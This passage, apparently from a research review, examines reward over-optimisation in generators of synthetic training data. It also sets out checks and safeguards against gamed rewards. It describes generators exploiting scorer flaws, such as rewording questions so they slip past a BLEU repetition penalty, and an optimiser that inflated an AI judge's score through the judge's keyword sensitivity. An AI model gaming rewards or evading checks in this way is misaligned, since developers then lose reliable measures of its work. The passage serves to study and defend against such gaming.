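The reasoning is similar to that in the best-of-eight example. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ different answers. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the scorer provides no more information, and further optimisation can only exploit its errors.

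Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The predicted shape fitted their measurements closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 when the comparisons had no noise. However, they tested it only by picking or reweighting existing answers, and leave reinforcement learning to future work.

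### What is different about data generators

All this theory concerns the value of single texts, but a student trains on a dataset. The generator's reward is an average over sources $x$ and rewrites $y$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Suppose three rewrites of a page score 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9. A generator that writes each of them a third of the time gets an average reward of 4.93, while one that always writes the first gets 5.0. The reward is therefore highest when the generator always writes the same output for a given source, even if the alternatives are almost as good.

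A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ works against this. The optimal generator under the penalty writes each text with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the text's reward. With RePro's weight of 0.005, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes this figure, and real training stops long before reaching that optimum, but a penalty this small does little to preserve variety.

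A dataset with one fixed rewrite per page can still be varied, because the pages differ. Monotony is more likely when a generator rewrites the same pages repeatedly, as SynPro's does, or when the same choice scores well on every page. A dataset can fail even if each text in it is good. Suppose ten web pages about a lighthouse all contain the same ten facts, and a generator writes one question and answer from each page. Learning the year of construction would lower the student's loss on the reference set by 0.05, and learning any of the other nine facts would lower it by 0.04. Each time a fact is repeated, it helps half as much as the time before.

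| | Ten texts on the year | One text on each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score of every text | 5 | 5 |
| Texts that are faithful | 10 | 10 |
| Average influence, each text scored separately | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Actual fall in loss from the whole set | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The ten texts on the year get the higher reward but teach the student only a quarter as much. The scorers are right about every text, so the generator has not gamed them. The problem is that the reward averages scores that each describe one text on its own.

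Yu and Xiong checked whether SynPro's rephrasings keep the variety of their sources. They sorted 500 texts into eight clusters by meaning, and 99.2% of the rephrasings stayed in the same cluster as their source, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. This is good evidence that rephrasing preserves topics, but eight clusters are too coarse to reveal repeated phrases. The test also left out questions and answers, where the generator determines what the questions cover. As a finer measure, Yu and Xiong used how well a separate language model could predict the texts. SynPro's output was much closer to human writing on this measure than the untrained generator's, but they report that a gap remained and that model-generated text may be inherently less diverse.

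Over-optimisation is also harder to notice in a data generator than in a chatbot. Yang and colleagues could grade their model every 20 steps because a judge can score an answer as soon as the model writes it. Harm from training data appears only after a student has trained on it. With SynPro's small student, measuring the curve at ten points would take more than 60 times as much compute as training the generators. Shorter student runs might miss damage that builds up slowly.

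### Generators of practice tasks

Some systems have run the loop between generator and student for many more rounds. Their generators write practice tasks, mostly in mathematics, and receive rewards that depend on how well the student solves them. The papers call the generator a proposer, challenger or questioner, and the student a solver. Most of these generators work without a source document, so they show what can happen without grounding.

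In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles. An environment that runs code turns each proposed task into a valid problem with a known answer, and the generator's reward is higher for tasks from which the student can learn. R-Zero, a system from the same year, has no such check. The student answers each question several times, and the answer it gives most often counts as correct. If that answer has a share $p$ of the attempts, the generator's reward is

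$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) sets out. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0.2 when nine out of ten do. The idea is to favour questions at the edge of the student's ability. But a question with a missing condition can also split the student's answers, so a broken question may earn as much as a hard one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related objection, that the reward captures only how confused the student is.

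Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions per round from R-Zero's generator and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was well posed. The share judged well posed fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero filters the questions before the student trains on them, keeping those with moderate agreement, and this lowered the fifth-round share further, to 27.6%.

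The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of task made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping questions with similar wording, as measured by BLEU, and deducting more reward from questions in larger groups. The generator kept the groups small by changing the wording, notation and numbers, so questions of the most common type fell into 22 separate groups. If a batch of 200 contained 44 such questions, each would lose 44/200 = 0.22 if they formed a single group, but only 2/200 = 0.01 if they were split equally into 22.

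The student's average on seven mathematics tests started at 46.2%, peaked at 49.1% in the third round, and dropped to 34.6% by the tenth. Of the results described here, this is the clearest case of a student getting worse as its generator continues to train. The student also learned from its own majority answers, so the decline is not purely over-optimisation. By the tenth round, only 2% of its majority answers to valid questions were right. RePro and SynPro don't depend on a student's answers in this way.

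Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the student.
- *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has programs compute the answers. It reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% to 63% as the generator improved.
- *J-Zero* (2026) retrains its judge along with the generator and the student, because a fixed reward model may limit how far they can improve.

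R-Quest, a method from Li and colleagues, uses the reward to discourage broken and repeated questions. It first trains the student to reject broken questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The generator then gets a negative reward for any question the student rejects in most of its attempts. To detect repetition, a fixed copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the reward is removed if any of them match. A question has a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is of the same type as it, and a 6% chance if 30% is.

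With these changes, at least 94.5% of the generator's questions were valid from the fourth round on, and the student reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth. The student's scores still collapsed late in the run without the validity check, and declined more mildly without the repetition check.

With this remedy, the final student rejected 86% of broken questions in a held-out set, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of valid ones. Stricter control of repetition, which compared each question with 16 others, made the questions more varied but the student worse, possibly because it removed harder versions of familiar tasks.

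### Must it happen?

Some gap between the reward and the student's progress is almost certain to open up if training continues long enough, because no scorer measures usefulness exactly. A decline in the student is likely but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reaches a similarly limited verdict on the wider literature, finding evidence for shared ways of failing but not for one universal law. The argument for expecting a decline runs as follows:

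1. Scorers make errors.
2. Training finds texts that benefit from those errors.
3. Such texts harm the student.

Scorers almost certainly make errors. For example, RePro's faithfulness checks would pass a rewrite that had lost the word "not". SynPro may limit over-optimisation by re-estimating influence in every round, so that the generator has no fixed target to exploit. The formula of Gao and colleagues partly supports this. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and retrains the scorer before each, the predicted final score rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the curve's constants stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to $d$.

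Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on new comparisons over four rounds. This narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the model from its original weights each round. When training continued from the latest weights instead, a model that had over-optimised did not recover.

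SynPro refreshes less than this. The student changes between rounds, but DataMan, the faithfulness checks and the FLAN reference set stay the same. R-Zero's reward also came from the latest student in every round, and its questions still deteriorated, so refreshing the student is not enough to prevent this.

Optimisation can find errors that nobody has pointed out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised an AI judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting the judge's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in its history of earlier attempts had directed it to this weakness. RePro's fastText run is the nearest equivalent for a data generator.

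Grounding narrows the search. A generator that must stay close to its source can't fill a corpus with one type of mathematics question, and its worst faithful rewrite is probably dull or redundant rather than false. But a faithfulness check doesn't constrain the style or, in question-and-answer data, the choice of questions. It can also let the generator omit facts, as apparently happened with the Gallipoli casualty figures.

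Short training runs are weaker protection against over-optimisation. RePro trained for 2,000 steps and SynPro for 600, while the medical model in *Rubric Dropout* peaked at about step 240. A few hundred steps can therefore be enough for over-optimisation, though this comparison doesn't show that RePro went too far, because steps aren't equivalent across systems with different batch sizes and learning rates.

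The least certain part of the argument is whether the errors harm students. Li and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a student on 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were broken in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The student's average score rose from 46.2% to 49.9% with the repaired questions and to 46.5% with the broken ones. The broken questions were clearly worse training data, but they may have been useless rather than harmful. Training a third copy on the 766 valid questions alone would show which.

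The best evidence against a decline is that RePro's and SynPro's rewards rose together and their students improved. A student with 2 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 0.586 with SynPro's data, compared with 0.545 with repeated human text and 0.578 with fresh text. SynPro also has a partial safeguard, since it uses the student's loss rather than the rewards to decide when to end its loop.

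Rising rewards don't rule out over-optimisation, though. The medical model's reward on its training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, when the stronger judge's score was already past its peak. The students' gains are better evidence because they show that training the generators did more good than harm overall, but they don't show that training stopped at the best point. The published results would be the same even if a generator from halfway through RePro's run would have produced a better student.

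## Checks and safeguards against gamed rewards

A developer who suspects that a generator is gaming its rewards can score its output with a different measure, examine the dataset as a whole, or train a student model on it. The checks that give the best evidence about the student also take the most compute.

### Held-out scorers

A held-out scorer is not used to reward the generator during training. If the generator has only learned to exploit a flaw in its reward scorer, its score from the held-out scorer should improve little.

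Yu and Xiong trained RePro on DataMan scores, then scored its rewrites with the fastText classifier. The top tenth of RePro's rewrites score above 0.2. The same cut-off is about 0.03 for the best rival method and 0.018 for the human text. Yu and Xiong conclude that this gain cannot come from overfitting to DataMan, because fastText played no part in the generator's training.

That conclusion does not rule out errors that both scorers share. Suppose training raises the DataMan score by 1 point, of which 0.3 reflects more useful text, 0.4 comes from a tidy explanatory style that both scorers overrate, and 0.3 comes from a quirk of DataMan alone. On the same scale, the held-out score would rise by 0.7. The 0.3-point difference between the two gains exposes the quirk, but more than half of the held-out gain is still error from the overrated style.

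DataMan and fastText could easily share this kind of bias. DataMan learned from GPT-4's ratings, and many of the fastText classifier's good examples are synthetic text in the style of an AI assistant. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised the average score on all three of their classifiers. Those classifiers use the same 110-million-parameter embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent classifiers would be.

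RePro's quality-only generator would be a better test of fastText as a check. It reached high DataMan scores, but its student did no better than one trained on a prompted model's rewrites. If its rewrites also score well on fastText, a high fastText score doesn't show that rewrites are useful for training. Yu and Xiong don't report those scores. FastText also selects the rewrites that the student trains on, so it works as a check only on the pool before selection, which is where they applied it.

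SynPro allows a direct comparison between a reward judge and an independent measure. Yu and Xiong had its generators turn 1,000 unseen documents into questions and answers. The judge that had supplied the faithfulness reward rated 96.1% of the trained generator's output as faithful, compared with 34.8% for the untrained generator. Most of the untrained generator's failures were wrong or unsupported answers, and the rest were off-topic questions.

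An independent check used another model to find named entities, such as people and places, and compared those in each output with those in its source. Recall was above 80% for 76% of the trained generator's outputs and 62% of the untrained generator's. If recall of 80% or less counts as a failure, training removed 37% of the failures, compared with 94% by the judge's count.

Some of this difference may be gaming, since the generator trained against the judge and could have learned which wrong answers it accepts. But the two measures would differ even if the judge were perfect. Recall here probably means the share of an output's names that also appear in the source, though the paper doesn't give a formula. A false answer can pass by using only names from the source. In one SynPro source, Alexander Hamilton complains about the militia system. An answer in which he praises it would pass the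 entity count and should fail the judge. A faithful answer with "US" in place of "United States" might fail the entity count if the software compares names letter by letter.

If both measures count whole outputs, at least 20% of the trained generator's outputs pass the judge but fail the entity count (96.1 − 76), and at least 27% of the untrained generator's outputs pass the entity count but fail the judge (62 − 34.8). The entity count supports the claim that training improved faithfulness, but not the claimed size of the improvement. Human labels for a few hundred outputs would give a better estimate, but the paper reports none.

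Yu and Xiong used a second embedding model, jina-embeddings-v5-text, to measure how similar rephrasings were to their sources. SynPro's average was 0.94, the highest of the three generators they compared, and its scores varied the least. This makes it unlikely that the generator was exploiting a flaw specific to BERTScore. Similarity is a weak check for contradictions, because embedding models are often insensitive to a missing "not". It also doesn't penalise copying, since an exact copy would score a perfect 1.

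### Checks on the whole dataset

Scoring texts one at a time can't show whether many of them are alike. SynPro's cluster test, in which 99.2% of rephrasings kept their source's topic, looks at many texts together. However, the clusters come from the same jina model as the similarity scores. A rephrasing that is very similar to its source will rarely fall in another cluster, so the cluster test adds little evidence beyond those scores.

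Yu and Xiong calculated perplexity with a 400-million-parameter model trained on 61.2 billion tokens of fresh human text. The untrained generator's output was bunched at low perplexity and lacked the long tail of hard-to-predict texts found in human writing. SynPro's spread was closer to that of human text but still narrower.

A narrower spread of perplexity can be a sign of collapse, which removes rare words and facts first. But it can also mean that a rewriter has removed typing errors and leftover web code, as it is supposed to, because these are hard to predict too. Perplexity alone can't distinguish the two. The cluster and perplexity tests can detect that a generator has lost something, but not that it has added anything useful, since an exact copy of the corpus would pass both perfectly.

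Counting how many outputs begin with the same text can catch repetition that topic clusters miss. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3 and SmolLM2 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to turn web pages into mathematics problems, and examined 1,000 outputs from each. Every Qwen3 output had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. A scorer that checked the format would have given Qwen3 the higher score. But 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times.

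SmolLM2's data produced better students than Qwen3's, with an average score of 16.55 against 14.49 across four output formats. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse" in Qwen3's output. SmolLM2's earlier training also included rewriting tasks, which may explain part of the difference. In a wider comparison, rigid formatting correlated fairly weakly with student performance (−0.29). The generators in these comparisons were prompted models, but the count would work just as well on one trained by reinforcement learning. It takes almost no compute, and neither RePro nor SynPro reports it.

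### Training a student

The strongest check is to train a student and test it on material that played no part in any reward. Yu and Xiong did this with SynPro's 1.1-billion-parameter student, measuring its loss (lower is better) on DCLM, the corpus that supplied the sources, and on two separate collections of text, C4 and the Pile.

| Student's training data | DCLM | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
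| Repeated human text | 2.855 | 3.359 | 2.923 |
| Human text and RePro's rewrites | 2.815 | 3.299 | 2.849 |
| Human text and SynPro's rewrites | 2.771 | 3.242 | 2.772 |

SynPro lowered the student's perplexity by 8% on DCLM, 11% on C4 and 14% on the Pile compared with repetition. A student that had learned only the style of generated text, or the format of a question-and-answer test, probably would not improve this much at predicting text from other collections. The actual student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing gets 25%, also rose from 30.5% to 33.3%.

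Another result suggests that the influence reward did not mainly teach the format of FLAN, its reference set. Yu and Xiong fine-tuned the finished students on FLAN itself. If SynPro's advantage had come from familiarity with FLAN's format, the repetition student should have caught up and removed most of it, but SynPro's lead on the nine main tests shrank only from 4.1 percentage points to 3.7.

These tests are good evidence that SynPro's data helps, but weaker evidence about gaming, because they don't compare students trained on data from different versions of the generator. Without held-out losses for students trained on data from an untrained generator, or from one saved halfway through reinforcement learning, the tests can't show whether more training of the generator had stopped helping the student.

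Compute is the main obstacle to such comparisons. For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, training the generators with reinforcement learning took 29 H100 hours, writing the data took 89, and pretraining the student took 496. Testing one more version with a full student run would use about 17 times as much compute as training the generators did. For the 400-million-parameter student, the ratio is about six.

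Testing generators on smaller students is a partial solution, because it can identify a bad generator but may misrank good ones for larger students. Niklaus and colleagues trained students of four sizes on data from generators of five sizes. The smallest generator, with 270 million parameters, produced the worst data for every student. The 1-billion-parameter generator produced the best data for the two smaller students, while the 12-billion-parameter generator produced the best data for the two larger ones.

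Random variation also matters when the differences are small. When the same researchers repeated their training runs with different random seeds, scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, which hardly affects a gain of 5 points. But if two versions of a generator differ by half a point, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take three students per version to make the difference twice its standard error.

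### KL penalties and gates

Safeguards are meant to prevent gaming rather than detect it. Researchers have tested many of them only on models that answer questions or make images, so their value for data generators is less certain.

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the model it started from, where the scorers are more likely to be accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

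The penalty has another weakness, which *GARDO* (2025) describes for image generators. If the original model was equally likely to produce two outputs, the penalty treats them the same, and the reward alone determines which one becomes more common. The penalty does little to discourage a phrase such as "Despite initial advances", because it is ordinary English. It works better against output like the endlessly repeated "el año en el año", which the original model would almost never write.

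A stronger penalty reduces the advantage of a gamed text but doesn't reverse it. With RePro's small penalty weight, if two texts are initially equally likely, an extra reward of 0.1 for one makes it hundreds of millions of times as likely as the other at the theoretical optimum. With DeepSeekMath's larger weight, it is still 12 times as likely. RePro and SynPro use the same weight and report no runs with other values, so the effect of the penalty on their generators is unknown.

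Gates and thresholds deny reward to outputs that fail a test. The best evidence for using them on a data generator comes from *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its generator reads a document and writes answers that the document does not support. A second model, the detector, trains on these answers to recognise unsupported claims. The researchers run the detector ten times on each answer, and the generator's reward is the share of runs in which the detector fails to flag the answer as unsupported. If the detector fails all ten times, the reward is zero, because the answer is too hard for it to learn from.

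With this reward alone, the generator could earn a high reward by writing faithful answers. The detector rarely flagged them, and the reward formula counted each correct decision not to flag as a miss. A faithful answer that the detector wrongly flagged once in ten runs earned 0.9. That answer would then enter the detector's training data with the wrong label.

The researchers added a gate that required an answer either to leave out the known correct answer or to name something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then produced refusals and meaningless replies, which also leave out the correct answer, so the researchers gave such replies a reward of −1. They report that ablations confirmed that these safeguards suppress gaming.

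Each gate in this sequence stopped a specific way of gaming the reward, but only after the researchers had noticed it. A gate is also a scorer with its own flaws. This gate uses named entities, much like SynPro's independent check, and a check is no longer held out once it affects the reward.

### Several scorers, or newer ones

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that are specific to each. The formula for how much of a high score reflects true value shows how far this can go. Let the true value have variance $V$, the errors that all scorers share have variance $S$, and each scorer's own independent errors have variance $P$. With $k$ scorers, the fraction of a high average score that reflects true value is

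$$\frac{V}{V + S + P/k}$$

If $V = 1$ and $S = P = 0.5$, the fraction is 50% with one scorer and 62% with four. Adding more scorers can never raise it above 67%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models withstood over-optimisation better than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds rather than only different fine-tuning seeds. Some gaming remained because all the members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators produced a smoother reward for answers to school mathematics problems, but late in training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

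*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that developers can't use disagreement between scorers to detect errors the scorers share. It also separates errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally from errors that depend on the answer. Only the second kind changes which answer scores best. A scorer can therefore overrate every answer for a page by the same large amount without harming a data generator trained with GRPO.

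None of these experiments used a data generator. When training one, adding a scorer that uses different information may help more than adding a second quality classifier. For example, a faithfulness check can catch an invented date that every quality scorer accepts. RePro and SynPro already combine scorers in this way.

Another option is to retrain the reward model as the generator changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that if the reward model stays fixed while an image generator keeps learning, the generator can find and overfit the reward model's scoring flaws. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduced over-optimisation in chat models, though each round helped less than the one before.

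Retraining a scorer on a data generator's latest outputs improves it only if the new training labels are right. *Hallucination Self-Play* trained a generator and a detector alternately, so the detector learned from the generator's latest answers. The small detector improved until it matched or beat much more advanced models. But the method labels every answer from the generator as unsupported, so without the gates, retraining would have taught the detector that some faithful answers were unsupported.

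### Stopping early

Developers could avoid much of the damage by stopping the generator's training before the student's performance declines, but they need a way to tell when the decline begins. In a representative chat-model run in *EvalStop* (2026), the score on outside tests peaked about 55% of the way through and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Stopping training at the right time can improve results considerably. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade the model during training. The model's score on science questions peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 steps. Its score on medical questions fell much less.

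Data generators lack such a convenient outside score. Yu and Xiong tuned RePro's reward weights partly by monitoring the rewards on validation pages. This can reveal overfitting to the training pages, but not gaming, because the same scorers are used on both sets of pages. They then trained the generator for a fixed 2,000 steps.

SynPro has a better stopping rule for its overall loop, which ends when another round no longer lowers the student's loss on FLAN. This rule uses a real student, but FLAN is also the reference set for the influence reward. The loss on C4 or the Pile would be a more independent signal, and measuring it would take little extra compute because the student has already been trained. Neither loss would show when to stop within one round of reinforcement learning, since the student trains only between rounds.

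### Keeping human text in the mix

Mixing human text with generated text limits the harm from gamed rewards without changing what the generator learns. Niklaus and colleagues measured the effect with 1.2-billion-parameter student models and four formats of generated text. Training on DCLM, the best human corpus they tested, gave a score of 13.77.

| Format of the generated text | Generated text only | Half generated, half human |
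|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding human text helped in every case, mostly by restoring performance on tests of everyday language and commonsense. It also made differences between the datasets harder to see, as the gap between the best and worst formats was 2.9 points with generated text alone and 1.0 with the mixture. A developer who wants to detect a flaw in a generator should therefore also train a student on its output alone, even if the final student will be trained on a mixture.

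The best proportion of generated text varies widely. In the same study, every share from 10% to 90% beat human text alone, with the best results between 60% and 80%. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, the best 3-billion-parameter student used 125 billion tokens of generated text in a run of 1 trillion, or about 12.5%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives about 25% as the best share for a 6-billion-parameter student, but that was the largest share tested, so the optimum could be higher.

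The source of the generated text may explain much of the difference. Niklaus and colleagues used generators already trained on other data, while the bootstrapped method learns to write new documents from the student's own corpus. The choice of test also matters. In a smaller experiment with the bootstrapped method, most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion generated tokens, but the student's predictions of ordinary text kept improving after that point.

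RePro provides the clearest evidence on mixing human text with the output of a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Its smallest student did better with equal parts of human text and rewrites than with either alone. Yu and Xiong also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student with more rewrites and the same amount of human text. Two parts rewrites to one part human text worked about as well as equal parts, but three to one worked less well. They think this is because the larger set included lower-quality text, so the proportion itself may not have caused the drop.

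### Reading samples

Reading a generator's outputs can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Yu and Xiong noticed by looking at rewrites that the generator rewarded by fastText had adopted an academic tone. They also read many of RePro's final rewrites and found no repeated formatting or loss of variety, though they don't say how many they read.

Reading a random sample often misses rare faults. If one text in 1,000 has a fault, a person who reads 100 texts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a dataset the size of FinePhrase, which Niklaus and colleagues built from 1.35 billion generated texts, the same fault would affect 1.35 million texts. Reading can't reveal some effects, however many texts a person checks, such as the picture that training on a generator's rewrites left in GPT-2's weights.

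When checking outputs by hand, it helps to read the highest-scoring rewrites, which are the most likely to contain a trick that training has reinforced, and texts on which two scorers disagree, which may expose a flaw in one of the scorers. Reading a rewrite beside its source makes additions and omissions easier to see. Comparing rewrites of the same page from early and late in training can show which habits the generator has picked up. Template collapse is harder to notice, because each of Qwen3's mathematics problems could look acceptable by itself, but sorting the outputs by their opening words makes the repetition obvious.
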